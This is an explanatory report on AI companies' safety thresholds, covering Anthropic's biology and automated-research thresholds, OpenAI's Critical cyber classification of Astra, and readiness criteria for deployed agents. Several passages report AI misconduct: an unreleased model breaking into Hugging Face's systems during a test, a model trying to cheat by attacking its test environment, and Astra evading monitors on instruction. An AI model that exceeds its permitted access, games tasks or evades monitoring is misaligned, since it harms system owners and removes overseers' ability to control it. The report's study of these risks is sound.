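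The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and blocked email and chat so that nobody outside could help. The models had no safety filters. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

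The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Very few did.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

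Here *P* is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, the researchers found no benefit on the trial's main measure, and none on any single task when they counted everyone who had enrolled.

The 95% confidence interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

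The benefit was easier to see in partial progress than in the pass-or-fail results. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The participants' records help explain why they didn't get further. AI gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they had to assemble DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner, but got them right about as often as the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

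#### What the null result leaves open

The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference more often than not.

The result is much weaker evidence about later models. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced the models that the participants used, and they have released several stronger ones since. A better model might avoid some of the obstacles, such as wrong DNA sequences, but others, such as clumsy hands, may take longer to go away. People have also had another year to learn how to get good answers from AI. A second trial could settle some of this, but the models it tested would probably also be out of date by the time its results appeared.

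The results could understate what a real attacker could do, since an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks or with other people. They could also overstate it, since the participants had a working laboratory and unfiltered models, and an attacker may have neither.

Even with a perfect measurement, people could disagree about what a threshold's wording means. Anthropic's threshold concerns models that "significantly help" people with basic training. Suppose a trial with thousands of participants established that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7%, a ratio of 1.4. Some readers would call that significant help and others wouldn't, because the policy doesn't define the term with a number.

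None of this makes the May 2025 decision look foolish, because the trial began in June and Anthropic had to choose before anyone could know the result. Whether the company chose well depends on what it knew then and on the cost of the safeguards, which Anthropic describes as reasonable.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic had trouble telling whether it had crossed the threshold for automated research, even though it has far more data about that threshold than about a biological one. It has more data because automated research is the company's own work, while a biological threshold concerns what somebody outside the company could do with a model.

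The threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if models could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation. The second route has two further conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities. It compares the pace both with what it would expect and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI. Second, automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

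The two conditions set different standards of proof. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but it only has to find the cause plausible.

#### What doubling means

The policy's example of normal progress is a ninefold gain per year, which becomes 81-fold at double the rate. A footnote splits the ninefold gain into threefold growth in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms.

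Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.0 of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress. Cotra estimates how far apart the two are:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. In the footnote's example, if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three times their usual pace, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.
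2. Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own labour with computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

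Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models speed them up about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to the estimate. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and its second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a company that watched for doubled productivity would have raised the alarm long before one that watched for doubled progress.

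#### METR's measurement

Researchers have had trouble measuring the effect of AI on their colleagues directly. METR rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report partly because the argument relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. Earlier research by METR had also shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR found that its experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers became unreliable too, because developers held back work they expected AI to help with.

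For its November assessment, METR instead looked mainly at how fast the models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

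The public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Applied to Anthropic's ninefold example, the estimates look like this. (METR measured index scores and not effective computing power, so the right-hand column is only an illustration.)

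| Pace compared with normal | Where the figure comes from | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal progress | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | Low end of METR's interval | 27-fold |
| 1.9 | METR's central estimate | 65-fold |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 81-fold |
| 2.8 | High end of METR's interval | 470-fold |

The threshold is well inside the interval, so we can't tell from these data which side of it Anthropic is on. The interval also understates the uncertainty. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR says it would not be surprised if the true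 figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The choice of models also affects the conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that an outsider who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. That argument does not hold once the unreleased models are included.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is more confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. The 80% estimate is enough to meet the threshold's second condition, which requires only a plausible and substantial contribution from AI, but it doesn't settle whether the first is met. If other factors sped up progress for three generations of models, Anthropic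 should arguably count that faster pace as normal, which would make the recent acceleration look smaller.

All these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and may not apply to messier work. METR also had better evidence than these figures, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public report. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

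#### A crossing that Anthropic expects

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document about the model's abilities and risks. In it, the company said it did not think the model had met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

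Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, thinks both statements can be true, because the first concerns one model and the second where the company's research is heading. That seems right, and it shows why the words "or expect" matter. Without them, Anthropic could have kept saying that it had not met the threshold.

Including expectations makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. A company that waits for the scores will always be late. Anthropic's filings suggest that this has already happened. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that it had failed to identify one in time in the past.

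But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't name the future models or say when it expects the speed-up or how large it will be. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. Forecasts in this area have also been poor. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

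In this case the expectation was inconvenient for Anthropic, which had to tell investors that it had met a threshold for serious danger. A less scrupulous company could use the same wording to delay that finding by saying it expects progress to slow.

### Acting on a probability

A company can decide when to add safeguards without first settling whether a model has crossed a threshold. It needs an estimate of the probability that the model has crossed it, and some idea of how bad it would be to add safeguards unnecessarily or to omit them when they are needed.

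Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards, *L* the loss if the model has crossed and has no safeguards, and *p* the probability that it has crossed. Without safeguards, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the safeguards prevent the whole loss, the company should add them when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and an unprotected crossing costs 20. The company should then act once the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

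| Probability that the model has crossed | Expected loss without safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | Wait |
| 4% | 0.8 | 1 | Wait |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1 | Add safeguards |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | Add safeguards |
| 90% | 18 | 1 | Add safeguards |

The probability can take any value from 0 to 100%, but the company's decision about these safeguards changes only at 5%. A small piece of evidence that moves the estimate from 4% to 6% therefore matters more to the decision than a very large one that moves it from 30% to 90%. Testers should concentrate on evidence that could move the estimate across 5%, even if a different experiment would teach them more about the model.

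This also explains the phrase "cannot rule out", which developers use a lot. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, since nobody can be completely certain that a model lacks an ability. In practice it means that the probability that the model has the ability is too high to ignore, so it is a threshold on probability instead of ability. In the example it should mean "above 5%". If a company doesn't give a number, staff who agree about the evidence may still disagree about whether they have ruled something out, for example because one wants the chance below 1% and another is satisfied with 20%.

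People can likewise doubt that a model has crossed a threshold and still want safeguards. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the research threshold by mid-July, although METR considered it plausible that it had. Somebody who put the chance at 30% would lean the same way, but given the costs in the table, 30% is six times the probability needed to justify the safeguards.

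#### Cheap and expensive precautions

The same evidence can justify one precaution and not another. If the loss is still 20 but the precaution is a pause in development that would set the company back 10, it should pause only if the probability exceeds 50%. This helps explain why Anthropic could act on ambiguous evidence in biology. Filters were a manageable burden, whereas its old policy for automated research could have required a long pause.

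The precautions that take the least effort make sense well before anyone is sure a threshold has been crossed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the lower research threshold in its old policy, which called for a written case about the risk of misaligned models. It promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly stronger models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. A report takes little effort compared with a pause, so Anthropic didn't need to be nearly as sure.

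#### Testing with the safeguards on

A company that is unsure can also gather more evidence and use the rule to help decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, both costs build up evenly over a year, and a six-month trial will show for certain whether it has.

| Plan | Expected cost over the year |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2 |
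| Safeguards all year | 1 |
| No safeguards during the trial, then follow the result | 1.05 |
| Safeguards during the trial, then follow the result | 0.55 |

In the last plan, the company pays 0.5 for safeguards during the trial and has a 10% chance of needing them for the other six months, which adds an expected 0.05. The company does best by adding safeguards first and removing them if the trial shows the model doesn't need them. Waiting for the result without safeguards is slightly worse than skipping the trial and keeping the safeguards on.

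The calculation assumes a perfect trial of a model that stays in use. Real trials are less decisive, as the one with 153 novices shows. If a stronger model replaces the tested model after six months, the result may also come too late to save anything.

#### Where the numbers come from

Applying the rule requires a probability that the threshold has been crossed, and no test produces one. Somebody has to weigh the scores, the trials and the reasons to distrust them, then defend an estimate. Using thresholds tied to specific dangers therefore depends on argued judgement, which is supposed to be the alternative to such thresholds. People who favour judgement still need to say how probable a crossing has to be before they act.

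The costs are harder to agree on than the probability. If an unprotected crossing would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 20, the company should act at a probability of 0.1%, and no available test can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.05% one. For the very worst dangers, then, the rule mostly means that a company should take any affordable precaution well before tests show anything notable. If safeguards prevent only half the loss, the probability at which the company should act rises from 5% in the first example to 10%, because the same spending prevents less loss.

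The answer also depends on whose losses count. The company pays for the safeguards, but most of the damage from a biological attack would fall on other people. If the company counted only a tenth of that damage, 2 units instead of 20, it would wait to add safeguards until the probability of a crossing passed 50%. Given the same evidence, a regulator that counted all of the damage would want the safeguards at 5%.

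## Do thresholds set in advance hold when they are reached?

Suppose a company decides to add safeguards once there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Two years later, a model reaches 5% a month before its launch. The company can delay the launch or conclude that 5% was too cautious. People who favour thresholds think the earlier decision makes a delay more likely, while others prefer overall judgement because they think the company will know more by then and should be free to use that knowledge.

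### The case for deciding early

When a company writes a rule years ahead, no launch depends on it. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has paid to train it, salespeople have promised it to customers, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. None of this is evidence about the danger, but it makes the people assessing the danger want to find that the model is safe to release. If the rule was written before this pressure began, they can reply that the company has already decided what to do.

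An early rule can be worth keeping even if it is wrong more often than fresh judgement would be. Imagine ten decisions about whether to release a model. Under a strict rule, the company needlessly delays four safe models, at a cost of 1 unit each. A panel of experts under commercial pressure gets nine of the ten right but approves one release that does 20 units of damage. The rule produces four times as many mistakes and a fifth of the harm. (This assumes that delay is cheap, which Anthropic disputes for a company whose competitors carry on.)

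### The case against

People who write a rule early may not yet understand the danger. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy has two examples. Under the 2023 version, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, did not require those safeguards and should lead to more testing instead. Anthropic also lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

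Keeping those two rules would have wasted effort without making anyone much safer. Anthropic changed them in October 2024, seven months before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, so it is fairly easy to believe the changes were honest corrections. A change made in the week a model reached the threshold might be just as sensible, but outsiders would have much less reason to trust it.

This objection applies less to OpenAI's rule for models at its Critical threshold, because the rule named no particular safeguard. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That is reasonable for a developer that knows it can't yet say what will be needed. The weakness is that OpenAI would write the missing standard itself, possibly while development of a valuable model was on hold. OpenAI seems to have seen this problem, since it wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update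 the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### What happened with Astra

In August 2026, a model called Astra reached the threshold before the update arrived. Shortly before that, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, which roughly means that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

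Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

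#### The evidence for the classification

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because some of the flaws could have appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it advice. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and produced working attacks.

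Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" group.

The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many, and cited Irregular's results in support. Instead it chose the classification that was worse for its launch, which is some evidence that it applied the threshold honestly.

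#### What OpenAI paused

Headlines used the word "pause" for several different decisions. Most concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Paused it from 7 August and let it resume piece by piece; a significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
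| A large training run for future versions of Astra | Held it back until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Was still holding them back on 1 September |

OpenAI never stopped developing Astra, because smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. The slowdown was still a substantial burden for the company, which estimated that its new monitoring alone needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using.

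#### Who could use it

OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. At first only a small group of testers could use them, and approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested requests for proof-of-concept attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, Astra completed 2.4% of them under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

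Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own security weaknesses.

#### How good were the safeguards?

There is decent evidence that Astra was harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Those tests left out the extra filters that OpenAI runs on its products. Four outside companies attacked Astra with its safeguards in place, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with cyberattacks, and says it added protections against them.

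The evidence is weaker on whether Astra might do harm of its own accord. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

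OpenAI's second line of defence is to monitor Astra's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI was therefore relying more on monitoring at a time when monitoring had become less dependable.

### Did the threshold hold?

Several outsiders described the delay as a threshold working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the "first public example" of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the analyst Patience (2026) credited the Critical finding with triggering new internal safeguards and a "phased, trust-gated rollout", but also noted that the model had become harder to monitor.

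A comparison with Anthropic seems to support this reading. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI slowed down in the same month that Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI still had a rule about halting, while Anthropic had dropped its own. But the companies had different models and were worried about different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

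The effects of the threshold are also hard to separate from those of the breach. The two-week pause followed the breach, and a company whose model had just broken into someone else's systems would probably have tightened security whatever its framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The threshold's clearest effects are the measures specific to Astra, such as the monitoring that began on 7 August and the restricted access at launch.

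The opposing reading is that OpenAI met its rule by deciding, after the fact, what the rule required. OpenAI had no standard for Critical safeguards in April 2025, and its framework still had none sixteen months later. *Path to Astra* finally described what such safeguards had to do, but the same post declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. Safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious use and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI gave no figure for either requirement, so it is difficult to say what would have counted as failing.

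OpenAI's 2025 standard for High models was to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that this "doesn't really say anything" because it would sound right for any level of danger. OpenAI later used the same phrase for Astra, one level above High.

The order of events also meant that the rule on halting was never fully tested. It was written for a situation in which OpenAI has a Critical model and lacks adequate safeguards, and OpenAI never publicly called a model Critical while admitting that it lacked them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development "as required" by its framework, but the framework's word was "halt". OpenAI could answer that in August it had only failed to rule out Critical, and that the safeguards were ready by the time it reached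 a firm finding. That is a fair defence, and acting on suspicion is better than waiting for proof, but OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it announced the finding.

Both readings are partly right. The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act within a day, tell the public and make real sacrifices, and a company with no threshold might have done less. But OpenAI had not specified how good the safeguards had to be. Outsiders can confirm the delay, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if its safeguards had been noticeably worse.

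Some people conclude that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, describes US lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents at several companies.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

Press accounts of the planned rewrite were blunter than OpenAI's own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI's framework "no longer fits the systems it is now building". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated. OpenAI had said only that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and that it would bring together its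 safeguards for training and deployment.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. It classified and released Astra under its April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's current protections from research to public release but does not replace the framework.

Changes to OpenAI's other framework, the one for California and the EU, are easier to follow from outside because OpenAI promises to publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. Its top tier for cyberattacks matches Critical, but it leaves out the explicit instruction to halt development, which appears only in the document that OpenAI is rewriting. It has a more general requirement that OpenAI not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

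When the new version appears, readers could check whether it contains a standard for Critical safeguards that a model could fail, and whether Astra, as OpenAI released it, would have met that standard.

### When competitors do not follow

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written exceptions or conditions that depend on what other developers do. OpenAI starts with a requirement and may relax it if a competitor is careless, while Anthropic starts with more freedom and accepts a requirement if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are careful.

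#### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI has set conditions for lowering its safeguards when another developer has a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Outsiders can check some of these conditions more easily than others.

| What OpenAI must do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Rigorously confirm that the other system exists and lacks comparable safeguards | Test the other system if it is public; almost nothing if it is still inside the company |
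| Judge that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk | Only the reasoning that OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Acknowledge the change publicly | Whether there was an announcement |
| Keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show it | Try the same attacks on both products and compare the results |

The public announcement is the most useful condition, because everyone would know that OpenAI had used the exception. In its posts on Astra's classification and release, OpenAI defended the decision by citing its own safeguards, not anyone else's lack of them.

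Competitors can also affect the result less visibly. OpenAI's advisory group already weighs the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary assessments, which don't require an announcement. The group could conclude that a safeguard is good enough partly because attackers have other options, and outsiders might never learn how much this influenced the decision.

#### Anthropic's commitments related to competitors

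Anthropic lists three situations in which it accepts extra duties. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead | Competitors' published test results, but not their unreleased models |
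| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does | Whatever safety arguments the competitors publish |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Whether Anthropic adopts something comparable |

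The first two situations leave out many cases. Neither promise to delay applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful. The same is true if that competitor is careful but secretive, because Anthropic needs strong evidence of that care. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of producing such evidence, all four would do so only 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

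Anthropic concedes that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in. Outside the three situations, only its looser promise to consider pausing applies.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its research threshold shows how hard these promises are to check. If a highly capable model is imminent, the promise to delay depends on whether anyone else will soon have one. In September, OpenAI judged Astra to be below even its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That is at most weak evidence that Anthropic was ahead, because the two companies define their thresholds differently and OpenAI may have better models that it hasn't described. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to announce whether it thinks it has a clear lead, so a reader can't easily tell whether the promise is in force.

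Outsiders can check more when Anthropic uses competitors as a reason to go ahead. If it believes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and defends its own decision partly on the ground that it adds little, its Risk Report must cover four further subjects:

- How its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.
- How much that comparison affected its assessment of the risk.
- What benefits come from continuing.
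- What it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Readers can check whether the report covers each of these, and Anthropic must disclose where it has removed text from the public version. OpenAI's clause requires the company to make an announcement and give evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the careless competitor's. It does not require OpenAI to explain the benefits or what it has done to get that competitor regulated.

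## How an organisation can write readiness criteria

OpenAI set its standard for Critical safeguards in the same post where it declared that Astra had met that standard. Most organisations that use AI never train a model, but they can also leave setting a standard until late. For example, a team may buy a system, connect it to live accounts, and decide how many mistakes are too many only after the mistakes have started. With a readiness criterion, the team sets that limit in advance, for one system doing one job.

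Imagine an insurer with an AI agent for small claims of up to $2,000, such as cracked phones and stolen bicycles. The agent reads the claim, the policy and any photographs, and works out what to pay. The insurer wants to widen the agent's permissions in four steps:

| Step | Who decides the payment | What happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Suggesting | A claims handler, who can look at the agent's suggestion | It wastes some time, unless the handler adopts it |
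| 2: Drafting for approval | The handler, who approves or corrects a finished settlement | It reaches the customer if the handler misses it |
| 3: Settling under a limit | The agent, for claims of up to $500 | It reaches the customer, but the sum is small |
| 4: Settling alone | The agent, for all small claims | It reaches the customer and may stay hidden until an audit or a complaint |

### Why a grade or a score is not enough

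The agent has the same abilities in all four rows, so the insurer can't use a grade of its ability to decide which step it is ready for, just as the hospital couldn't use one to decide whether its model should set drug doses without a pharmacist. Readiness depends on what the job is, how much harm a mistake would do, how much the agent may do unasked, who checks its work, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Some mistakes are much harder to undo than others of the same size. If the insurer pays a customer $300 too little, it can send the rest later. If it pays $300 too much, it will probably never get the money back. If it refuses a valid claim, the customer may give up, and then nobody at the company will learn of the mistake.

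The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners similar advice. (It writes "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of October 2026.) It suggests that banks classify risk by the possible consequences, how much agency they give the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. The framework doesn't cover insurers, but the same reasoning applies to them.

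A benchmark score also doesn't show whether anyone can tell an agent's good answers from its bad ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and said how confident it was, and the less confident verdicts went to human review. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%, but to reach a combined reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A hospital that chose by benchmark score would see almost no difference between the two, and could end up paying for about a third more reviews.

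The combined reliability is a weighted average. If the agent settles a share *c* of cases by itself and gets a proportion *a* of those right, and people get a proportion *h* of the remainder right, then:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Suppose the insurer's agent settles 70% of claims and gets 99.5% of them right, while handlers settle the rest and get 98% right. Together they settle 99.05% of claims correctly. If the agent is worse at spotting the claims it should pass on, and so gets only 98.5% of its own share right, the total falls to 98.35%. An insurer that tolerates errors in up to 1% of settlements could accept the first arrangement but not the second.

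### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have long rated how close a technology is to use. According to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*, NASA introduced a seven-level scale in the 1980s, and a white paper extended it to nine levels in 1995. Each level records the kind of test a technology has passed, from a published principle to a successful mission. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea for software that learns from data. The middle column below condenses NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

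| Level | NASA | Machine learning version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Ideas and mathematics |
| 1 | Basic principles reported | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Possible application described | Tests in a simulated setting |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Sound prototype code |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | Demonstration on real data |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | Handover from researchers to a product team |
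| 6 | Prototype handles realistic, full-scale problems | Code good enough for customers |
| 7 | Prototype works where people will use it | Integration with existing systems |
| 8 | Finished system passes its tests | Final tests, then a decision on whether to deploy |
| 9 | System succeeds in a real mission | Deployment, with monitoring |

At the end of each level of the machine learning version, a panel reviews the work and either approves it or hands back a list of tasks. The head of the research team can act as the whole panel at Level 0, but by Level 8 the panel has to represent everyone with a stake in the product. A short document called a TRL Card goes with the technology and records its owner, data, known weaknesses and intended use. The sample card, for a program that examines brain tissue, includes warnings that a human expert must take part and that nobody has validated the program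 for other diseases.

Lavin and colleagues also allow a system to move back down the levels, which they call a "switchback". This can happen when a team discovers a gap while connecting the parts, or when reviewers send one component back. Some switchbacks are compulsory, such as when a change to a deployed system returns it to Level 7 or lower. Lavin and colleagues regard switchbacks as a normal part of development, and think that trying to prevent them can stifle useful work.

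#### What fits general-purpose models badly

A readiness level describes a technology in a particular use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The same model might be at Level 9 for summarising letters and Level 4 for settling claims. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) draws on earlier European work to argue that a statement about readiness means little until someone specifies the scope. On the paper's own nine-level scale, if a system is said to have a broad ability but the evidence covers only a narrow one, it gets the lower level that the evidence supports for the broad ability.

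The levels also describe where a technology has worked, but give little information about how often it fails or who is harmed when it does. Vasquez and colleagues cite national security case studies in which commercially mature systems, at the top of the traditional scale, scored as low as 1 on a scale that added conditions such as governance, data and staff preparation.

Another difficulty is that Lavin and colleagues wrote for teams that build their own models. An insurer that rents a model over the internet can't inspect the experiments behind the lower levels, but it can still use the upper ones, since Lavin and colleagues let a team start with a ready-made model at Level 3. They complain that teams usually adjust such a model a little and deploy it, skipping Levels 5 to 7. At those levels, the insurer would discover problems such as a claims database that stores some sums in cents.

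The rule that a system is only as ready as its least ready essential part is worth keeping. If an insurer's well-tested model sends payments through a connection that someone wrote last week, the whole payment system is only as ready as that connection.

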